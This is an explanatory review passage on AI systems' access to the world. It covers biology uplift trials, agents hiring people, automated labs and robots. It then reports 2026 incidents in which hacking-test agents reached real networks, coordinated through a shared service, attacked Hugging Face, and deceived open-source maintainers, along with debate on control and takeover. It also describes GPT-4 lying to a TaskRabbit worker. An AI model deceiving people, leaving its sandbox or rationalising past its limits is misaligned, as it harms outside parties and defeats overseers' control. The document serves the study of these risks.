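The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without, though the gap could be chance ($p = 0.059$). People with AI also got further within the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

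Hands-on skill explains part of this result. A beginner has to judge by eye whether cells are healthy and handle them without contaminating them, and these skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Small weaknesses also compound over a long procedure. If a procedure has ten steps and a beginner succeeds at each with probability 0.8, independently, the chance of finishing is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. At 0.9 per step, it is about 35 percent. So help that makes little difference to a beginner today could make a large difference once it improves every step somewhat.

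Bad advice was another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested a 21 percent success rate at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had chosen materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes behind many of the wrong choices, and handle badly worded questions better. Still, 17 of the 29 people who had made workable choices failed to produce the DNA.

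The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

Other laboratory trials have been even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. In one, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The five with AI tended to do better, but five people per group is too few for a conclusion. In the other, Anthropic found no evidence of a benefit from AI among eight people.

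AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI may add much more to digital analysis than to physical work.

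Planning is also digital work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. It also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at keeping cells alive.

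Developers still rely on planning tests because laboratory trials take months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. The report acknowledges that the trial did not cover laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

All the laboratory trials recruited beginners, because the worry is that a chatbot might help a malicious amateur. They provide less evidence about an AI system that is trying to get laboratory work done. If such a system has money, it can look for a trained technician, who already has the skills the volunteers lacked.

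### Hiring people

AI systems have already used hired help, though only for simple work. In 2023, before GPT-4's release, researchers tested whether it could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI described the exchange in its report on the model. The researchers had helped GPT-4 considerably, including with operating the website.

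In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and sent messages when it needed physical help. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some items below cost and gave discounts.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and book them for errands. Early jobs included holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it.

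None of these jobs was dangerous, and Andon Labs' employees knew they were taking part in an experiment. The cases show that an agent can pay someone for a few minutes of work, but they don't show that it could run a secret project with a large staff. Still, hiring someone is much easier than persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI from confinement, because fair pay is usually enough and workers such as couriers rarely ask why a job needs doing.

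Each extra person also adds a chance of discovery. If a project needs 20 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

People hired to help with a dangerous project are less likely to recognize the danger if each sees only a routine part of the work. Specialists are more likely to notice, since a technician with the skill to do dangerous work will often recognize it. This gives society some protection even from an AI system with plenty of money, but the protection weakens as machines replace the specialists.

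### Laboratories that take orders from software

In an automated laboratory, software controls machines that measure, mix and move samples. Some of these laboratories accept orders over the internet from customers who never visit.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, links to one of the largest experiments of this kind. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the machines could prepare them, and the machines ran the tests. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of producing the protein fell to 40 percent below the previous best.

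People had chosen the goal and built the laboratory, and they still prepared and loaded the ingredients, improved the laboratory's procedures and supervised the machines. The experiment covered only one protein and one production method, so it does not show that GPT-5 could manage an unfamiliar project.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, told it where the ingredients were and supplied live webcam photographs of the robot's work surface. The assistant mainly supplied information and the robot did the work that requires steady hands, so the poor results of the Boston volunteers are weak evidence about what a model could do with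 a well-equipped automated laboratory. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using their results to estimate the effect of AI connected to such equipment.

Even with automation, a model can produce ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) that Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, the laboratory tested 211 of them, or about one in 1,500, and 17 bound to their targets as well as required.

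With so few tests available, the model's choice of tests matters. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions, hid what the laboratory did next and had the agents choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The score may slightly understate their ability, because the criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, and another experiment may sometimes have been just as good.

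Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedical research with mathematics, where a computer can check many candidate solutions at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and often give only a partial answer. Zitnik describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal." Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

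Even a very intelligent system can't deduce every experimental result in advance, so the time and expense of experiments limit what it can do. How much they limit it depends on the project. The GPT-5 experiment suited automation unusually well because each test was small and a machine could measure the result. If a drug has to be tested in animals for a year, a more intelligent model can't shorten the test.

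### What robots can do unaided

Robots do best in places that people have arranged for them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research laboratory for robot safety, point to warehouses and ports, where companies have redesigned the space to suit machines. Self-driving vehicles are also widely used, but they mainly have to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to touch things constantly and in many different ways.

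The simplest way to connect a language model to a robot is through a tool call. The model could send a drone a destination, and ordinary flight software would keep the drone stable. The public tools that Stein counted include some for steering drones. A tool call works when the robot already has the necessary skills and the model only has to choose when to use them.

A vision-language-action model combines the two more closely. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and its output controls the motors. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen," Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 first predicts a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate. A separate part of the network then produces a short sequence of movements, starting from random values and adjusting them in stages until they form a usable motion. The robot carries out the movements, takes in new images and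 repeats the process.

π0.5 can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Alt and colleagues stress that this ability does not come from its language training alone. Developers trained it on a mixture that included movements from many different robots, images from the web and steps that people had labeled by hand. A chatbot therefore doesn't become a skilled mechanic when someone connects it to a pair of mechanical arms. Even models trained on large collections of robot data tend to fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, and they do worse with new objects, instructions and surroundings.

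The shortage of versatile robots offers less protection than it may seem to, because people can still do most of what robots can't. Better robots would matter most for work that nobody would knowingly agree to do, or that would take so many people without robots that somebody would probably report it. Alt and colleagues make this argument about coups, which have so far depended on the cooperation of many soldiers.

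Robots are also harder to restrict than software. Shutting down a fleet may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection allows remote shutdown but also gives attackers a way in. Researchers have hijacked robots with written instructions on posters and bags, a physical form of prompt injection. Existing safety standards mostly aim to prevent violent collisions, often with fences, and don't cover harm without a collision, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler.

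### Checks that bind every system

An affordance depends partly on the environment, so a supplier who refuses dangerous orders restricts everyone, including a stolen model, a model whose developer set no limits and a human criminal. Such checks matter most where restrictions from developers and users are missing. However, each check closes only some routes, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that one can infer little about overall risk from blocking one pathway without examining the alternatives.

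**DNA orders.** Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous microbes and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to do this, has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity. Companies outside the group may not screen, and many countries have left screening voluntary. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it.

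Screening can fail if a supplier doesn't take part, if the software doesn't recognize a new danger, or if an employee of a respected institution exploits its reputation. It also covers only projects that need custom DNA. An automated laboratory could screen its orders too, but its staff would have to judge the purpose of a whole experiment, which is harder than comparing DNA sequences.

Banks generally have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, so an AI system can't sign up under an invented name unless it can defeat the check. UK AISI tests for that ability in a set of tasks that measure whether models could copy themselves to outside computers. The set also includes buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They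 did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. The tasks are simplified, so a real bank should be harder to fool.

A system may not need to deceive anyone to use an account that requires an identity check, because the check establishes who owns the account but not who or what decides how to use it. If a business gives an agent access to its account, the agent can act under the business's verified identity. A person can also open an account and let a system use it for a fee. Someone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, although exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often require one.

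Banks cap transfers and hold suspicious ones, whatever limits an AI agent's owner has set. European rules generally require two kinds of proof for an electronic payment, such as a password and a phone, though some small payments are exempt. This requirement doesn't stop an agent if the owner gives it both proofs or approves its payments in advance. No bank caps transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet that its owner controls directly.

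Payment limits work better against large purchases than small ones. They could slow a system trying to equip a factory, but hiring someone for an errand costs less than an ordinary shopping trip. Regulators would need to spot patterns across many small payments. Stein's count of payment tools was part of a trial monitoring project with British financial authorities. It might give them early warning of where agents are starting to handle money, but it can't show what a particular payment is for.

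**Manual control of critical equipment.** Some equipment has a physical safeguard that software can't override. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, lacked one and gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had some of the same software errors, but separate hardware kept its beam from firing when the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Such a safeguard works the same way whether the bad command comes from a programming error, a hacker or an AI system.

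Manual switches can also help people recover after an attack. In December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Employees drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours.

This protection is uneven, because each operator decides how much manual equipment to keep. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American power companies had no manual backup like the one the Ukrainians used. Manual control also fails if the person at the switch relies on false readings from the computer or no longer knows how to run the equipment. Alt and colleagues expect the second problem to grow, since people lose practical understanding of a process once machines run it. An operator who wants manual control as a safeguard therefore has to pay people to practice work that a machine normally does.

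## Agents that acted beyond their intended limits

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had told the agent to change nothing without permission. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, was supposed to ask before buying anything, but in February 2025 it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, after the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap ones.

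Replit's agent already had enough access to delete the database, and Operator was already logged in to a shop, so neither agent had to get past a barrier. In both cases the limit depended on the model following its instructions. Replit responded by automatically separating the database that developers work on from the one that customers use. After that change, an agent that ignores its instructions can still damage the app, but not the customers' data.

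### Three failures in tests of hacking ability

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed more serious events. Most happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden data. The testers had switched off the filters that block hacking in the public versions so that they could measure the most the models could do. These agents were skilled at hacking, had been told to hack and had few of the usual safeguards, so their behavior is poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave.

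Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the real systems of outside organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic reported three such incidents in July, and in September it reported a fourth that had happened in January. The word "escaped" in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) is misleading, because the models didn't have to bypass any restriction to reach the internet.

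OpenAI's agents were also supposed to stay offline, but they compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test machines needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that was connected to the internet. The isolation therefore depended on that service, which had vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

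UK AISI's agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but one tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainers. This time the agent did not break out of its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected an agent to use it against real people. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. As in the accidents of 2025, the agent acted within the access that people had given it.

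One incident can involve more than one of these causes. In May, some of OpenAI's agents that were meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another in the package service. OpenAI found that the agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because they all had a login for the service. OpenAI had meant the service for fetching software, but anyone who could store a file there could also leave a message.

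On August 4, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents. In one, a model broke into a real website. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted at least four such disclosures within a month.

### How often it happened

Across the seven models that UK AISI tested, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Claude Mythos 5.

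| Tester | Model | Runs out of bounds | Share | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | Allowed |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | Allowed |
| AISI | Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | Allowed |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | Forbidden, but open by mistake in some runs |

The runs in the UK tests were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Ten runs may therefore represent fewer than ten separate decisions to go out of bounds.

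Anthropic's figure is tiny partly because it is a share of all 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought an agent could have got online, and in most of them the agent may have had no open connection. The share measures how rarely all the necessary failures happened together, so it can't be used to predict what a model would do with an open connection and a task it couldn't finish.

To study that, Anthropic later built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. But they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might do so less often in a real network.

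There is a count of agents for OpenAI's tests, but no exact rate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found during six days at the company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board joined it.

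### Why the agents went looking

An open connection lets an agent reach a stranger's computer. One reason agents tried to, which appears in all three sets of tests, is that their task had no permitted solution. In one test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

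In two of Anthropic's incidents, agents turned to outside systems after failing to reach their practice target. In another, the agent did so after trying and failing to abandon its task. Some of UK AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. These obstacles can't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other UK AISI runs went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

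Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both behaviors became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested this kind of explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic ran in the same simulations behaved as badly.

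It is unclear what the agents believed. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had changed its mind. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward conclusions that would let it continue.

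The July account also included a somewhat reassuring case, in which an unreleased model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic repeated the case, the model continued most of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

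Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI similarly found, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. A model's false belief about its surroundings therefore can't fully excuse the behavior.

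Testers were also slow to notice. UK AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic about three days after the first unsanctioned action and shut down the runs within an hour. At OpenAI, one team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and getting online. On June 27, staff responding to an alarm decided they didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who handled a more serious alarm on July 5 didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

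Anthropic took the longest to notice. It found the January incident only in August, in a search it began after OpenAI's disclosure. The first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything either. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

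### Ordinary mistakes, or a race to find them

On one reading, ordinary, fixable engineering errors explain these events. Someone left a connection open, trusted a single piece of software, granted more access than a task needed or set a task that nobody could solve. Least privilege would have prevented much of this. If this reading is right, incidents should happen mostly where people make these mistakes and become rare once testers seal and monitor their systems.

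Anthropic's cases fit this prediction well. All four came from tests built by the same partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the evaluation supply chain, not in four separate model failures. Anthropic's scan covered many kinds of tests and training and found no other incident as severe. OpenAI found that running agents with the software and standing instructions of its public products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure.

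Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also emphasizes human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. On this view, talk of an AI "going rogue" distracts from the people who gave it the task and the access.

The other reading is that capable agents find errors faster than people remove them. If so, agents will often find another gap after one is closed, developers with quite different systems will have similar incidents, and arrangements that were safe for one generation of models will fail with the next.

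OpenAI's experience in July is the best evidence for this. On July 5 and 6, its engineers blocked the routes agents had been using and removed their shared login. They restarted the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were online again by a different route. UK AISI's case fits the prediction about generations. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough. Anthropic reports a similar problem in training. By spring 2026, it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to review them, it found faults in more than 10 percent.

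Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that similar behavior has appeared at several companies, all of which would make a lot of money by preventing it. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that the behavior is hard to train away. His claim is about the models' propensities, which matter because agents that never looked for gaps in a sandbox would be safe even if it were badly built.

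Agents defeated the hurried repair in July within about a day, but this doesn't show that they would have defeated a thorough one. OpenAI had left the package service in place, the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and the model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the service to communicate and get online.

A simple calculation shows what the two readings disagree about. Suppose that agents would find a particular flaw at an average rate of $f$ per day and people would find and fix it at a rate of $r$, with both searching at random. The agents get there first with probability

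$$\frac{f}{f+r}.$$

If people are nine times as fast, the agents find a given flaw first only 10 percent of the time. But if a sandbox has ten independent flaws, any of which would let the agents out, the chance that they find at least one first is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. The engineering view is that people can keep the number of flaws low and $r$ high. The rival view is that $f$ grows faster than $r$. It grows both when models improve and when a developer runs more of them at once. If thousands of agents share their discoveries, only one needs to succeed. But OpenAI and Anthropic now use their own models to search for flaws, which raises $r$.

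A long period without known incidents would favor the engineering view only if testers were looking hard enough to find them. For example, Anthropic seemed to have had no incidents in January until at least one became known in August.

### What the developers changed

The developers have acted on both readings. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has also investigated why Mythos 5 misbehaved. Anthropic says that secure systems are necessary but that its models should behave well even when those systems fail.

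All three organizations tightened network access. OpenAI removed the package service from the test machines and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls. Its new design allows for the failure of any single part. UK AISI is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, and its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep agents offline by default and to verify this before every test. It also asks them to have the model try to escape before a test begins, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

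Under Anthropic's other rules, testers should confirm that each task has a solution, list the allowed targets, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The first wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to think that whatever it finds is fake.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July that its stricter controls would slow its research. It later stopped all work on the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

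Monitoring changed the most. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or get online, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI extended its automatic review of models' reasoning to training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

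Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old incidents. The classifier that blocks actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the case involving Mythos 5. That monitor is also an AI model, and like Mythos 5, it accepted the argument that everything around Mythos 5 was simulated.

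## Whether the limits hold as systems become more capable

In several of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, agents ended up with access that nobody had meant to give them. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how likely the system is to gain wider affordances anyway. Call that probability $q$. Let $a$ be the chance of serious harm with the affordances the developer granted, and $b$ the chance with the wider ones. The risk is then

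$$R=(1-q)\,a+q\,b.$$

To illustrate how much depends on $q$, suppose that $a$ is 0.001 and $b$ is 0.2, which are invented numbers. Granting the wider affordances from the start would then carry a risk of 0.2. If $q$ is 0.01, the restriction lowers the risk to about 0.003, which makes harm about 67 times less likely. If $q$ is 0.3, the risk is about 0.061, and harm is only about three times less likely.

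A restriction can cut the risk by at most a factor of $1/q$, even if the granted affordances are harmless. At $q=0.3$, making them harmless would lower the risk only from 0.0607 to 0.06, so the developer should focus on lowering $q$. When $q$ is below about half a percent, most of the risk comes from the granted affordances, and trimming them further helps more.

The formula treats the gain in access as a single event, but one gain may lead to another. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) describe a loop in which a system with more control over its environment gains new affordances, which may make it more capable. A more capable system may then find weaknesses in its environment and gain more control. They argue for this loop but don't measure it. They also say that nobody can fully predict what a system will do in a field where it is more capable than they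 are. This makes $q$ hardest to estimate for the most capable systems.

### Withholding power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep capable AI from gaining dangerous access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the danger comes from power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than from intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate.

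Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps between a capable AI and a loss of control. The system has to gain a lot of power and then use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step, by aligning the system's goals with ours, because they doubt that anyone can prevent the first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they would focus on preventing the first step. Besides least privilege, they recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They would not require a person to approve every action, because reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or customers would switch to a less safe competitor.

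Their confidence depends partly on a forecast that, in most work, AI systems will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI. In chess, a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which matters in few other tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

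The quiz in which people earned less after Claude misled them counts somewhat against the second prediction. But the sums were small, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such tests show little about persuading someone to do something dangerous. The agents that got online in 2026 challenge their view more directly, because finding a flaw in a network doesn't require persuading anyone.

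Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces, reinforced by regulation, to favor control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures. But a car crash is hard to hide, and people quickly learn whose car it was. A company may never learn that its agent has reached a stranger's server, and the stranger may bear most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competitive pressure to grant wide access may be especially strong there.

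In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for making society more resilient without extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience mainly lowers $b$. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes a system less dangerous even after it has gained internet access and money. If such defenses cut $b$ from 0.2 to 0.02, the risk at $q=0.3$ would fall from 0.061 to about 0.007, although the restrictions on the system would be no more reliable.

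### Harm through the channel that makes a system useful

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that restrictions can't make a far more capable system both safe and useful. They give their reasons in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI buried in concrete is safe, but nobody can use it to cure a disease. To get anything from it, people have to let it affect the world somehow. If it may talk to only one person, Alice, and people want it to invent something no human could, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand. The AI can then act in the world through her.

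Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the AI manipulating Alice, though they think a sufficiently intelligent AI could, and they say people often mistake the argument for a claim about manipulation. Alice could refuse every request for more access and still cause a disaster by building what the AI describes, which is what everyone wanted her to do. In the model, their claim is about $a$, which could approach $b$ even if $q$ is zero, as the system becomes more capable and people ask it for more ambitious inventions. The ceiling on harm from a fixed list of actions gives little reassurance here, because Alice's list includes anything a person with a laboratory can do.

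The argument applies best to work that nobody can check. Engineers can often test a small version of a machine before they build the full one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like examining a machine from an advanced alien race that wanted to trick us. This is plausible for a new microbe that might behave differently a year after its release, but much less so for a proof or a short program that an engineer can read line by line.

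They also write that once people let an AI affect the world, "you lose the safety in the process." But people can lose some safety without losing all of it. The invoice assistant became much safer when it could no longer delete emails, and it lost almost none of its usefulness. Nobody knows whether such trade-offs will remain available with systems far more intelligent than we are. A Lawfare article lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

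Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the debate about boxes as quaint, because companies connect their systems to email and the web as fast as they can. They argue that if one company held back, a more reckless one would build the AI that mattered. People who are much more hopeful about restrictions in the short term hold a similar view on this point.

### Access that widens over time

Stix and colleagues think that limits on affordances can reduce the risk now and in the near future. In the longer run, they expect economic and strategic pressure to make people loosen the limits, and they think more advanced systems might get around the limits or persuade people to loosen them. Any of these would raise $q$, but they need different remedies. A better sandbox makes it harder for a system to get out, but it doesn't stop a company from giving its agent more access.

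They call the likely result a "state of vulnerability," in which a capable system has, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. That could be misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals nobody intended, or an ordinary malfunction. For example, when users asked some early GPT models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp," the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare. The models had no hidden goal, but a similarly unexpected error could be serious in a system that ran a power grid.

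Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, but they don't estimate how likely this is in a given year. The average wait would be a century if the yearly chance were 1 percent, and 100,000 years if it were one in 100,000. Their argument does support the weaker conclusion that nobody could prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. They recommend indefinitely preventing events that could trigger a loss of control, through tests before deployment, monitoring, limits on what a system can affect, and emergency plans.

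Someone also has to check whether a system's access is still what its developer intended. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki propose tracing every channel through which a system can influence the world. They would examine the model together with its tools, memory, login details and controlling software, the people who act on its output, and any connected system with broader permissions. For the invoice assistant, the channels include the employee who reads its drafts and the supplier's agent that answers its emails.

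They warn that a single overall safety score could hide one badly protected channel behind improvements elsewhere. Suppose the assistant has a 1 percent chance of gaining wider access through its web tool and, independently, a 30 percent chance through the supplier's agent. Then $q$ is about 0.307. Removing the web tool lowers $q$ only to 0.3, even though the company's table of restrictions now looks stricter.

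A list of channels may be out of date when a new model arrives, because affordances depend on an agent's abilities. Minai (2025) points out in *Bounded Alignment* that an agent can also discover new affordances through experience, as OpenAI's agents did when they began leaving messages in the package service.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that limits need continuing enforcement, because operators may expand a system's role after deployment. If changes come faster than people can assess them, safeguards may fall behind. A developer can avoid this by postponing a change until the safeguards are ready, although competition makes that harder. Decisions also become harder to reverse once an organization relies on the system. A hospital might keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off its scheduling system, yet have nobody left who can do the scheduling without it. To remain able to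 switch it off, the hospital would need trained staff and a tested substitute.

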